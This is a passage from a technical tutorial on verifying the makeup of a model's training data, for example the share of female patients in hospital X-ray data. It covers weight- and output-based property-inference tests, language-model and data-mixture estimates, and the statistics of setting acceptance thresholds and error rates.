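Regression would also let the hospital change the required proportion or the window without retraining anything, because it estimates α itself. A classifier that tests for about half female has to accept the middle of the range and reject both ends, and Duddu and colleagues had to train a new one for every required proportion. Regression is less confidential, however, since the hospital would learn roughly what proportion the developer used and not only whether it complied. A yes-or-no classifier gives only limited protection against this, because a hospital that holds the weights could run a regression anyway.

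### What the test costs

The verifier has to train both the shadow models, which took just under three hours for the X-rays, and the attestation classifier. On the same processor, Duddu and colleagues trained ten classifiers in 6 minutes for the census data, 12 for the citation network and 200 for the X-rays, so preparation for the X-rays took a little over six hours in total. Suri and Evans trained 800 shadow models for each proportion. If the hospital did the same for seven proportions, the shadow models alone would take about 16 hours at the same speed.

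The hospital does this work once for each requirement and can split it among several processors. It can then run the same classifier on every model that its shadow models resemble. The work may not be worthwhile, since *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that tests that use only a model's outputs are often more accurate.

### How far the method scales

Training hundreds of large models from scratch is too expensive for almost any verifier. But many developers now fine-tune an existing large model, often with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). This method keeps each original weight matrix fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, whose product *BA* is added to the original. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank-8 update has 64,000 numbers to train instead of 16 million. The update, or *adapter*, contains everything that fine-tuning changed, so it is a natural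 place to look for traces of the fine-tuning data.

Adapters have a version of the neuron-order problem, because infinitely many pairs of *A* and *B* have the same product. For example, doubling every number in *B* and halving every number in *A* leaves the product unchanged. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by breaking the product down into a standard set of components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Every pair with the same product gives the same components, which then go into a classifier.

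They tested this on adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, each trained on CelebA photographs with particular facial attributes. The classifier ranked an adapter trained on a given attribute above one trained without it about 90% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. An ordinary classifier given *B* and *A* directly did so 52% of the time. The method worked almost as well on adapters for a slightly newer version of the generator, so a verifier's shadow models may not need exactly the same starting point as the developer's. Results were much weaker for Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, where the figure was 61% for adapters trained on text expressing particular emotions.

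These tests checked which attributes defined the training data, not what share of the records had them. That is closer to distinguishing an all-female training set from an all-male one than to distinguishing a set that is 50% women from one that is 70% women.

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, tested for an even coarser property, whether an adapter's training data were medical, code, mathematics, non-English text or stories. Rane trained 36 adapters for a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, and tested each on a classifier that had seen no adapters from the same dataset. The classifier identified the right type of data for 42% of adapters from summary statistics of the weights and 64% from the model's outputs, compared with 20% for guessing. The figure for the weights is very uncertain because there were only 18 datasets. Its 95% interval, adjusted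 for having two adapters per dataset, is 19% to 64%, which includes the rate for guessing.

The weights did hold information about the data, because the same statistics always identified which of the 18 datasets an adapter had trained on, even when the adapters had seen largely different samples of it. The difficulty was finding something that medical datasets have in common. Rane suspects that the statistics were too crude, since they recorded the strength of the components but not their directions. They were also sensitive to the training settings. When Rane raised the rank from 16 to 64, the classifier labelled all five new adapters medical, although only one was.

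Researchers have mostly estimated proportions in a language model's fine-tuning data from the model's outputs rather than its weights. Huang and colleagues compared seven proportions of female patients, from 0.2 to 0.8, with only five or six shadow models for each. Their tests used the frequency of words in the generated text, or how well the model predicted given text. The largest networks used in these studies for reading a proportion from the weights are Suri and Evans's eight-layer image models. The accurate results on X-rays came from small networks on top of a fixed one.

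## Estimating the proportion from the model's outputs

A verifier can also give the model some records and study its answers, without examining the weights. The hospital could do this with X-rays of patients whose sex and age it knows, and so could a regulator with only a customer's access to an online service. Networks trained on different mixes of patients give somewhat different answers for the same X-ray, and a verifier can measure the difference in several ways.

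### The loss test and the threshold test

Suppose the hospital only has to decide whether the training data were 50% or 80% female. The simplest method is the *loss test* of Suri and Evans. The hospital assembles two sets of X-rays, one 50% female and the other 80% female, and measures the model's accuracy on each. It concludes that the training data had the same proportion of females as the set with the higher accuracy.

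The loss test needs no shadow models, but it assumes that the two sets are equally hard. If girls' ages happened to be easier to judge, nearly every model would do better on the 80% female set, and the hospital would reject honest developers along with dishonest ones. The *threshold test* corrects for this:

1. The hospital trains 50 shadow models on half-female data and 50 on data that are 80% female.
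2. It measures the accuracy of all 100 on both sets of X-rays, and keeps the set on which the two groups of models differ more.
3. It finds the accuracy that best separates the two groups and makes that the threshold.
4. It measures the developer's model on the same set and checks which side of the threshold the result falls on.

If the models trained on half-female data averaged 74% on the chosen set and the others 78%, the threshold might be 76%, and the test would classify a developer's model that scored 75% as trained on half-female data. The difficulty of the set no longer matters, because every model is tested on the same one. But the test still reduces each model to a single number, so a developer whose model scored 79% because of better scans rather than more female patients would fail.

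### The KL test

Suri and colleagues designed a test that uses more of the output. A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer, and their test compares these probabilities with those of the shadow models, one X-ray at a time. The comparison uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when they are identical. For a shadow model *N* and the model under test *M*, it is

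D(*N* ‖ *M*) = average over X-rays *x* of Σ_c *N*(*x*)_c · ln(*N*(*x*)_c / *M*(*x*)_c),

where *c* runs over the possible answers and *N*(*x*)_c is the probability that *N* gives to answer *c*. The test takes one shadow model from each group, *N* from the half-female group and *P* from the 80% female group, and calculates a vote:

λ = D(*N* ‖ *M*) − D(*P* ‖ *M*).

A positive vote means that *M* is closer to *P*, and a negative vote means that it is closer to *N*. The table shows the calculation for two X-rays, using made-up probabilities that the patient is over 132 months old.

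| | *N* (half female) | *P* (80% female) | *M* (under test) | Divergence of *N* from *M* | Divergence of *P* from *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First X-ray | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.0018 | 0.0163 |
| Second X-ray | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.0094 | 0.0046 |
| Average | | | | 0.0056 | 0.0105 |

For the first X-ray, the divergence of *N* is 0.60 · ln(0.60/0.57) + 0.40 · ln(0.40/0.43) = 0.0018. The second X-ray favours *P*, but the first favours *N* more strongly, so the vote is about −0.005, in favour of half female.

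One pair of shadow models is weak evidence, because each model has its own quirks. With 50 models in each group there are 2,500 pairs, and the sign of their combined vote decides the answer. Suri and colleagues used a random 80% of the pairs to save time, and drew half the test records from each of the two candidate distributions.

The test only chooses between two proportions. Suri and colleagues compared 0.5 with one alternative at a time, and left direct estimates of the proportion to later work because of the computation required. A hospital that accepts any proportion from 0.4 to 0.6 would need a rule for combining several such comparisons.

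### Why less access can do better

Suri and colleagues ran the KL test against the threshold test and the weight-based classifier. The table gives the distinguishing accuracy for a proportion of 0.5 against each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. (For the citation network, the comparison is between an average degree of 13 and other averages.)

| Models and property | Threshold test | KL test | Weight-based classifier |
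|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, share of women | 64.0% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Census, share of women | 61.3% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Census, share of white people | 59.4% | 83.7% | 75.4% |
| Texas hospital records, share of women | 51.2% | 82.5% | 51.3% |
| CelebA smile detector, share of women | 55.4% | 85.3% | 68.4% |
| CelebA open-mouth detector, share with high cheekbones | 50.1% | 76.7% | 88.6% |
| CelebA open-mouth detector, share with wavy hair | 50.6% | 62.1% | 86.1% |
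| Citation network, average degree | 50.1% | 92.6% | 71.9% |

An accuracy of 82.5% means the false-accept and false-reject rates average 17.5%. That error rate is too high for most purchases, and the average includes easy alternatives such as training data with no women at all.

The tests differed most on the Texas models, which predict a patient's surgical procedure. The weight-based classifier did no better than guessing for sex, race or ethnicity, while the KL test reached about 82% accuracy for all three. In their discussion, Suri and colleagues describe these models as leaking almost nothing, which matches the results of the older tests but not those of their own KL test.

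Anyone who holds the weights can also run the model, so in principle white-box access can't be a disadvantage. The weight-based classifier's weaker performance must therefore come from the method, and Suri and colleagues offer two reasons. The classifier works on the raw weights and does not compare the models' predictions. It also has to learn to recognise patterns among a very large number of weights, while the KL test does not use the weights and needs no such training. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments did not test them separately.

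The two open-mouth detectors show that weights can still hold information that this test of the outputs misses. Wavy hair has almost no correlation with an open mouth, so its share in the training data may hardly affect the detector's outputs. But the weights were also the better source for high cheekbones, which do correlate with an open mouth. Across four CelebA properties, Suri and colleagues found no clear relation between this correlation and the accuracy of the KL test. The hospital, which has the weights, should therefore try both methods on shadow models it has set aside and keep the better one.

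### What weakens the test

The KL test works with few shadow models, but more of them improve its accuracy. For the share of women in the census, accuracy was 73.0% with 5 shadow models per proportion, 82.5% with 50 and 89.7% with 400. The gain was smaller for race, from 77.2% to 84.7%. When Suri and colleagues reversed the X-ray task, so that the model predicted sex and the property was the share of younger patients, accuracy was 97.3% with just 5 shadow models.

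Using shadow models of the wrong type can reduce the test's accuracy more than using too few of them. When the model under test was a two-layer network trained on census data, the test was about 83% accurate with shadow networks of either two or three layers. Its accuracy fell to 69.7% with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and to 56.6% with linear models. Accuracy seems to depend on the shadow models being about as complex as the model under test. Simple models were also easier to test. When the shadow models and the model under test were all linear, the test made no errors.

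A second kind of mismatch arises when the verifier saves effort by building its shadow models on a ready-made image network but the developer trained its network from scratch. In that case, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 88.0% for the X-rays and from 85.3% to 71.0% for the share of women in CelebA. A regulator testing an uncooperative company's service may not know how the company built its model, and so risks both kinds of mismatch.

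Some services return only the final answer, without probabilities. The KL formula then fails because it requires dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. Suri and colleagues replaced the missing probabilities with 0.99 for the chosen answer and 0.01 for the other. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 77.3% for the share of women in the census and from 85.3% to 77.8% for CelebA. They recovered part of the loss by querying ten slightly altered copies of each record and using the share of copies that received each answer as a rough probability.

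The choice of queries also affects the test's accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, trained a classifier on shadow models' outputs for a fixed set of images. The classifier was right 89% of the time for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When they altered the query images with the kind of noise that misleads image classifiers, its accuracy rose to 96%.

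### An audit for missing groups

All these tests except the loss test need shadow models for the non-compliant proportions as well as the compliant one. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) describes an audit that only needs data with the compliant proportion, usually 50-50. The audit is meant for journalists and researchers who suspect that a company's training data left out a group and can't expect the company to help.

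The audit relies on overfitting, the tendency of networks to be more accurate on records close to those they trained on. Compared with a model trained on balanced data, a model trained only on men should do a little better on men and worse on women. An auditor looks for that pattern as follows:

1. The auditor trains one shadow model on balanced data.
2. The auditor runs batches of records through the audited model and the shadow model, and trains a simple classifier to tell from the average accuracy on a batch which model produced it.
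3. The auditor measures how much more often this classifier is right about batches of men than about batches of women.
4. The auditor repeats the exercise many times with a second balanced model in place of the audited one, to find out how large the gap becomes by chance.
5. The auditor rejects the audited model if its gap is larger than 90% of the chance gaps.

The last step fixes the false-reject rate at about 10%. Juarez and colleagues also report the AUC, which is how often the audit ranks an unbalanced model as more suspicious than a balanced one (50% for guessing). When a group was entirely missing from the training data, the AUC was between 80% and 100% in four experiments. It dropped quickly once the group was merely scarce:

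| Share of the larger group in the training data | Drug dosing: AUC | Drug dosing: models rejected | Income: AUC | Income: models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| 90% | 92% | 82% | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 63% | 38% | 71% | 41% |
| 70% | 58% | 24% | 59% | 24% |
| 60% | 49% | 12% | 50% | 15% |

The drug-dosing models recommend doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the two groups are white and Asian patients. The income models use census records of men and women. At an 80-20 split, the false-accept rate is about 60%, so the audit is useful for finding gross omissions but can't certify that a training set is balanced.

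A cruder audit compares only the model's accuracy for the two groups. This worked better on one set of face photographs, with an AUC of over 99% compared with 80%. But it failed on the income models, which were often more accurate for women even when the training data included few women. When the training data was 80% men, the cruder audit's AUC was 0.2%, so it was almost always wrong.

Juarez and colleagues also tested whether changes to the training data other than the balance of young and old faces would affect their audit. They kept that balance the same but mixed in photographs from a second source. The audit rejected 8% of these models, no more than its normal rate of false rejects.

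### Counting what a generative model produces

If a model generates data, a tester can estimate the proportion more directly by generating many samples and counting those with the property. In *PriSampler*, Hu and Pang (2023) did this without shadow models, using diffusion models, which produce new data by gradually removing noise. When the models generated table rows such as census records, each row listed the invented person's sex, and the counted proportions were within 2 percentage points of the true ones. For faces, they first trained a classifier to label the images, and the errors ranged from 0 to 7 points.

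Huang and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They fine-tuned three open models with seven or eight billion parameters each (Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3) on 6,500 dialogues from ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' questions and doctors' answers. In each training set, 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. To test a model, they gave it three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and had it continue each one 2,000 times as the patient. Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled each imaginary patient as male, female or unclear. They estimated the proportion as the share of female patients among the clear cases.

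Their second method needs shadow models. For each one, they generated about 100,000 texts per opening and recorded what share of the texts contained each word. They kept the words whose frequency was most closely related to the proportion of women, and trained a regression to estimate the proportion from those frequencies. The tester then generates texts from the model under test and feeds their word frequencies to the regression.

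The best method depended on the kind of fine-tuning. In *question-answering* mode, the model learns to produce the doctor's answer when given the patient's question. In *chat-completion* mode, it learns to predict the whole dialogue, including the patient's words. The table gives the error in percentage points, averaged over the three proportions.

| Model | Question-answering: counting | Question-answering: word frequencies | Chat-completion: counting | Chat-completion: word frequencies |
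|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Always answering 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points. In chat-completion mode, both methods do far better than this baseline, and counting is more accurate and takes much less computation than using word frequencies. For Llama-3, 500 generated texts were enough to bring the error below 2 points. In question-answering mode, counting does worse than the baseline, and using word frequencies does clearly better than the baseline for only two of the three models.

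Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a patient's sex usually appears in the question, which a model trained to answer questions never learns to write. When such a model has to invent a patient, it relies on its original training. Llama-1 produced 64% female patients before any fine-tuning and about 66% after question-answering training on data that were 30% female. For data that were 70% female, the error was only 1.5 percentage points, but probably by coincidence, because the model would have produced roughly that share anyway. A verifier who tried the method on a single model could easily be misled.

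Some of the correlations for the chosen words may be accidental, because the words were selected from a whole vocabulary using at most 42 shadow models. For Llama-1 in chat-completion mode, the best words were "his", "himself", "her", "he" and "female", all with absolute correlations above 0.93. For Llama-3 in question-answering mode, they included "squats", "cigarette" and "nifedipine", a blood-pressure drug, with correlations of about 0.8.

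The verifier also has to know which model the developer started from. When Huang and colleagues used Llama-3 shadow models to test Llama-1, the results in chat-completion mode hardly changed. But in question-answering mode, the error for data that were 30% or 70% female rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20, which is about the same error as always answering 50%. Asking the model directly what share of its training patients were female also gave errors of around 20 points for those proportions in most cases.

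Counting worked in both modes for some medical conditions, which come up in the answer as well as the question. For Llama-3, the estimated share of dialogues about mental disorders was within 1.5 points of the true 5.1%, and the share about digestive disorders was within 2 points of the true 12.7%. Pregnancy and childbirth made up 10.6% of the dialogues, but the estimate was off by 4.6 points in one mode and 7.7 in the other. Huang and colleagues suspect that the original model's safety training made it avoid the subject. They tested only one true proportion for each condition, so these results don't show how well the estimates would change with the true proportion.

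*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, is mainly about how further training can mislead both methods, but it first repeated them on unprotected models. The new test case was Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned on medical calculations, of which 3%, 5% or 7% used a particular formula for kidney function. In chat-completion mode, both methods were off by about 1 point, little better than the 1.3 points that always answering 5% would give. In question-answering mode, the counting method was off by 21 points and the word-frequency method by 0.9. The paper describes these two methods as the only ones shown to work on language models.

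### The mixture behind a whole language model

That description applies to fine-tuning data. Other researchers have tried to estimate the mix of broad sources, such as web pages, books and computer code, used in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) generated text from a model, starting from a random word or word fragment, and used a classifier to sort the text by source. The share assigned to each source roughly matched its known share of the training data.

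Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, added a correction for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of real code but also labels 20% of ordinary web text as code. If it labels 55% of the generated text as code, the true share π satisfies

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.55,

so π is 0.5. Luo and colleagues solve the same problem for all categories at once, by searching for the shares that best reproduce the classifier's average output. They score an estimate by its overlap with the true mixture, which is 100% minus half the sum of the errors. With six broad categories, the overlap was 94% to 95% for three models and 79% for a fourth. With 17 categories it was 62% to 66%, and with 87 programming languages only 30%.

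The high scores are less impressive than they look because web text dominates most of these mixtures. The training data of OLMo-2, an open model, was 95.5% web text, so answering "all web" would have scored 95.5%. The method scored 89%. It also did badly on some of the smaller sources, estimating that books made up 3.4% of OLMo-3's training data when the true figure was 12.6%. Errors of that kind would matter most to a verifier worried about an under-represented group.

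Luo and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the hospital's question, with more encouraging results. They trained small models on data in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the text came from a collection of prompts used to study toxic language. Their estimates of these proportions were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, which were in the right order but 2 to 3 percentage points too high.

The results depend heavily on how the tester prompts the model. For OLMo-1B, the overlap was 94% with neutral prompts and 23% with prompts that asked for an explanatory style. Luo and colleagues also warn that training a model to follow instructions, as most commercial developers do after pretraining, may shift its output away from the original mixture.

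A model's *tokenizer*, which divides text into the short pieces that the model reads, can also provide evidence without any generated text. Developers build the tokenizer before training the model. A common type starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so the order of the merges depends on the data used to build it. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses that order to estimate the shares of different languages and sources in the data. It estimates that books made up 7% to 26% of the data for the tokenizers it examined, including commercial ones. But a developer can build the tokenizer from different data than it uses to train the model, in which case the estimate describes only the tokenizer's data.

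## Setting the threshold for acceptance

The attestation classifier gives each model a score, and the hospital accepts the model if its score is above a threshold. The hospital can change the threshold without retraining anything. Raising it reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and lowering it does the opposite.

Suppose a classifier scores ten models of known composition. The five compliant models get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the five non-compliant models get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.75, the hospital accepts no non-compliant models but rejects three of the five compliant ones. At 0.45, it accepts one non-compliant model and rejects one compliant model, so both error rates are 20%. At 0.25, it accepts every compliant model and two of the non-compliant ones. Lowering the threshold can only add accepted models, so the false-accept rate never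 falls and the false-reject rate never rises. In this example, no threshold brings both rates to zero because the two sets of scores overlap.

Duddu and colleagues report results at three thresholds. The strict threshold holds the FAR at 5%, the lenient one holds the FRR at 5%, and the equal-error threshold makes the two rates equal. The table shows the results for two requirements. The hospital's is that half the X-rays come from female patients, with a window from 0.4 to 0.6, and the citation network's is an average degree of 11, with a window from 10 to 12.

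| Threshold | X-rays: FAR | X-rays: FRR | Citation network: FAR | Citation network: FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 47% | 5% | 76% |
| Equal-error | 21% | 21% | 16% | 16% |
| Lenient | 35% | 5% | 17% | 5% |

None of the three thresholds would satisfy the hospital. To keep the false-accept rate low, it would have to reject almost half of the honest developers. If it chose a threshold that rejects few of them, it would accept more than a third of the models that fail the requirement.

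### What the equal-error rate hides

The citation-network test has a slightly lower EER than the X-ray test, at 16% against 21%. But at the strict threshold it is much worse, rejecting 76% of compliant models compared with 47% for the X-ray test. At the lenient threshold, its false-accept rate is half that of the X-ray test. The EER misses these differences because it describes only one point on the trade-off between false accepts and false rejects, not how steep the trade-off is on either side.

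For the X-rays, the trade-off is fairly even. Moving from the strict threshold to the equal-error threshold raises the false acceptance rate (FAR) by 16 percentage points and lowers the false rejection rate (FRR) by 26. Moving from the equal-error threshold to the lenient one raises the FAR by another 14 points and lowers the FRR by another 16. For the citation network, moving from the equal-error threshold to the lenient one raises the FAR by one point and lowers the FRR by 11.

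This is probably because the test mistakes one particular kind of non-compliant network for a compliant one. The candidates for the average degree run from 9 to 17, so six of the nine values lie outside this window. If the verifier tests equally many models at each value, a test that accepted every model with one of those six values and rejected every model with the other five would have an FAR of one-sixth, or 17%, which matches the FAR at the lenient threshold. This explanation is a guess, since the published rate pools all six values, but a verifier could check it by counting the false accepts at each value separately.

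For five of the requirements that Duddu and colleagues tested, the EER was 19%. With the FAR held at 5%, their FRRs ranged from 39% (citation networks with a required average degree of 12) to 79% (census data with a required 10% of white people). A buyer who compared these tests by EER would think them equally good, but at a 5% FAR one of them rejects about twice as many honest developers as another.

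### Weighing the two errors

A fair comparison of thresholds has to count both error rates at each one. Duddu and colleagues remark that the EER is sometimes lower than the error rates at their 5% thresholds, and that this points to "a more optimal threshold". In the X-ray row, the EER of 21% is lower than the error rates of 47% and 35%, but each of those is paired with an error rate of 5%.

Doing so requires two more pieces of information, which are how much each error costs and how many developers comply. Let π be the share of developers whose data meet the requirement, *c*_A the cost of a false accept and *c*_R the cost of a false reject. The expected cost of testing one developer is then

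cost = (1 − π) · *c*_A · FAR + π · *c*_R · FRR.

Dividing by π · *c*_R does not change which threshold is cheapest, and it leaves a simpler expression:

*K* · FAR + FRR, where *K* = (1 − π) · *c*_A / (π · *c*_R).

One percentage point of false accepts does as much harm as *K* points of false rejects. The hospital should therefore keep lowering the threshold as long as this removes more than *K* points of false rejects for each point of false accepts it adds. For a single model, this means accepting it if its score is more than *K* times as common among compliant models as among non-compliant ones.

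If the two errors are equally harmful and half of all developers comply, *K* is 1, and the best threshold is the one with the lowest sum of the two error rates. The lenient threshold has the lowest sum in both examples. For the X-rays, the sum is 52 points at the strict threshold, 42 at the equal-error threshold and 40 at the lenient one, though the difference between 42 and 40 is small enough to be measurement error. For the citation network, the sums are 81, 32 and 22, so the lenient threshold is clearly best.

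Of the three thresholds for the X-rays, the lenient one has the lowest expected loss when *K* is below about 1.1, the strict one when *K* is above about 1.6, and the equal-error one in between. For the citation network, the lenient threshold has the lowest expected loss up to a *K* of about 5.9, and the strict one above that. An intermediate threshold might be better than all three, but the hospital would need the full trade-off curve to find it.

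The equal-error threshold is still useful to a hospital that knows nothing about the developers, because it makes the larger of the two error rates as small as possible. The hospital will decide wrongly about 21% of the time, whatever share of developers met the requirement. With the strict threshold, the share of wrong decisions could be anywhere from 5% to 47%. This argument holds only if the two errors are about equally bad, which they rarely are when one means a worse diagnosis for some patients and the other means a lost sale.

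A threshold of 0.5 on the classifier's score also involves assumptions. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) point out that most classifiers are designed to make the fewest errors overall, which weights each error rate by how common its class is. Suppose the hospital trains equally many shadow models at each of the seven proportions from 0.2 to 0.8. Three of the seven comply, so using a threshold of 0.5 with a well-calibrated classifier amounts to assuming that 43% of developers comply and that both errors are equally serious.

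Weighting the errors can also show that a test is not worth using. Rejecting every developer without testing has an FAR of 0 and an FRR of 100%, so its weighted error, *K* × FAR + FRR with both rates in percent, is always 100. The strict threshold for the X-rays has a weighted error of 5*K* + 47, which exceeds 100 once *K* is above 10.6. A hospital that considers a false accept 20 times worse than a false reject, and expects half of the developers to comply, would therefore do better to reject them all than to use any of these three thresholds. An even stricter threshold might help a little, but the hospital really needs better evidence. If a rejected developer can appeal to a more reliable check, a false reject does less harm and a strict threshold is easier to justify.

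### What a pass is worth

Once the hospital has chosen a threshold, it will want to know how often an accepted model is non-compliant. That share depends on π as well as on the error rates:

share = (1 − π) · FAR / ((1 − π) · FAR + π · (1 − FRR)).

Suppose 1,000 developers each submit an X-ray model, and 500 of the developers comply. At the strict threshold, the hospital accepts 25 (5%) of the 500 non-compliant models and 265 (53%) of the 500 compliant ones. So 25 of the 290 accepted models, or about 9%, are non-compliant. The table shows the same calculation for the other thresholds and for a population in which 900 developers comply.

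| Threshold | 500 comply: accepted | Non-compliant among them | 900 comply: accepted | Non-compliant among them | Compliant models rejected (900 comply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 290 | 25 (9%) | 482 | 5 (1%) | 423 |
| Equal-error | 500 | 105 (21%) | 732 | 21 (3%) | 189 |
| Lenient | 650 | 175 (27%) | 890 | 35 (4%) | 45 |

The share of developers who comply matters more here than the threshold does. If nine in ten comply, a developer who passes at the lenient threshold is more likely to have complied than one who passes at the strict threshold when only half comply.

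When most developers are honest, a rejection is weak evidence that a developer's claim is false, and a regulator should not treat it as proof. With 900 compliant developers, 423 of the 518 models rejected at the strict threshold (82%) meet the requirement. Even at the lenient threshold, 45 of the 110 rejected models meet it.

The best threshold also depends on the share of developers who comply. Suppose a false accept does ten times as much harm as a false reject. If half of the developers comply, *K* is 10 and the strict threshold causes far less harm than the other two. If 90% comply, *K* falls to about 1.1 and the lenient threshold causes slightly less harm than the others, because there are few non-compliant models to catch and a strict threshold mostly hurts compliant developers.

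A hospital that buys one model can only guess at π. A regulator that tests many models can estimate it from the share *A* that pass, with the same correction that Luo and colleagues made for misclassified text:

π = (*A* − FAR) / (1 − FRR − FAR).

If 65% of the X-ray models passed at the lenient threshold, the estimated share trained on balanced data would be (0.65 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.35), or 50%. The threshold may also change the share of honest developers who apply. A developer with unbalanced data has little to lose by applying if the test passes 35% of such models, while an honest one may not apply if the chance of rejection is 47%.

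The error rates also apply only to a single attempt. If the hospital lets a rejected developer retrain on the same data and apply again, the new model will get a somewhat different score because training starts randomly. With an FAR of 5% and ten independent attempts, a non-compliant developer would get a model through about 40% of the time. Models trained on the same data probably have similar scores, which would make the real figure lower, but limiting the number of attempts is a sensible precaution.

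### Why a measured 5% is not a true 5%

So far we have treated the error rates as known. In practice the hospital has to estimate them from a limited number of test models, and this affects where it should put the threshold.

A hospital that wants an FAR of at most 5% might choose the lowest threshold at which it accepts no more than 5% of its non-compliant test models. Tong and colleagues simulated this procedure by drawing 1,000 scores, roughly half from each of two overlapping bell curves, and setting the threshold the same way. The true error rate was within the 5% limit in only about half of 1,000 repetitions. Cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and averages the error over them, did no better. The observed rate is about as likely to be too low as too high, and the procedure adds no margin for this error.

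They propose a safer rule, which fixes the limit on one error rate and also the acceptable risk of exceeding that limit. Translated to the hospital's problem, it works like this:

1. The hospital sets aside *n* non-compliant models that played no part in training the classifier.
2. It scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. It chooses a limit α for the FAR, such as 5%, and a risk δ that the true FAR is above the limit, also perhaps 5%. (This α is not the proportion of women.)
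4. It uses the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, where *k* is the smallest rank for which

Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(*n*, *j*) · (1 − α)^*j* · α^(*n*−*j*) ≤ δ.

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* models out of *n*. The formula is based on the ideal threshold, which exactly 5% of all non-compliant models would exceed. The *k*-th lowest score falls below this threshold only if at least *k* of the *n* test models score below it, and each model does so with probability 95%. The sum is the probability that at least *k* do. It does not depend on how the classifier works or on the shape of the score distribution.

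With 100 test models, the rule allows only one false accept, not five. With 1,000, it allows 38, or 3.8%. More test models let the hospital set a less strict threshold with the same assurance, which means fewer false rejects. The hospital needs at least 59 test models, and with exactly 59 the threshold has to be the highest score of any non-compliant test model. To guarantee an FAR below 1% at the same level of risk, the hospital would need at least 299.

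A hospital with no fixed FAR limit in mind can choose one based on how many false rejects it will tolerate. It can read the limit off a plot like the one Tong and colleagues use, which shows, for every possible limit on one error rate, a range that probably contains the other. They tried this on yearly forecasts of state-led mass killing, where missing one is the more serious error and the data held only 60 cases. They concluded that analysts who wanted at most 40% false alarms would have to accept a limit of about 20% on missed killings.

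Duddu and colleagues measured their rates on models trained from the prover's part of the data, which the verifier does not see. They do not say which models they used to set the thresholds. A false-accept rate of exactly 5% on the prover's models suggests that they used those same models, since thresholds set on the verifier's models would usually give a slightly different rate. A real verifier couldn't do this, because it has to choose the threshold before it meets the prover. Its actual false-accept rate could therefore be higher or lower than the nominal 5%, and we cannot tell by how much from the published figures.

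### How precisely the rates are known

If a test accepts 5 of 100 non-compliant models, the 95% confidence interval for its true false acceptance rate (FAR) runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. If it accepts 50 of 1,000, the interval is about 3.7% to 6.5%. The hospital could hardly plan a purchase on the first result, because the true FAR could be more than twice the advertised 5%.

Duddu and colleagues report an EER of 0.00 for census data with no women, but a test that makes no errors in an evaluation can still have a true error rate above zero. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. No errors in 100 models means the true rate is probably below 3%, and no errors in 1,000 means it is probably below 0.3%.

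These calculations assume that the test models are independent, which Tong and colleagues also list as a limitation of their own rule. The hospital's test models aren't independent, because it draws all their training sets from one archive. Two random samples of 900 X-rays from the same 1,800 will share about 450. If the girls in the archive happen to have unusually mature bones, that affects every model. Training more models from the archive averages out the randomness of training and sampling, but doesn't remove the effect of the archive's quirks.

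Even a weak connection between the models can matter a great deal. If the test's errors on any two models have a correlation of ρ, then *n* models are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 1,000 models are worth about 91, and the uncertainty is roughly what it would be with 100 independent models. The hospital can look for the problem by repeating the whole evaluation on separate groups of patients, ideally from another clinic, and checking how far the error rates move. That is expensive in data, and as the hospital's archive shrinks, so does the quality of the shadow models.

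### Who has to prove what

The choice of threshold depends on who bears the burden of proof. A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim assumed to be true until the evidence against it is strong enough. The hospital could start by assuming that the developer's data comply and reject the model only if there is strong enough evidence that they don't. This limits false rejects and leads to the lenient threshold. Juarez and colleagues' audit for missing groups works this way, with a false-reject rate fixed at about 10%.

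The opposite approach is *equivalence testing*. The null hypothesis is that the true proportion lies outside the tolerance window, and the developer passes only if the evidence shows the proportion lies inside it. This limits false accepts and leads to the strict threshold. Drug regulators use the same logic for generic medicines. A manufacturer has to show that the body absorbs the copy to nearly the same extent as the original, and a small trial that merely failed to find a difference would not be enough.

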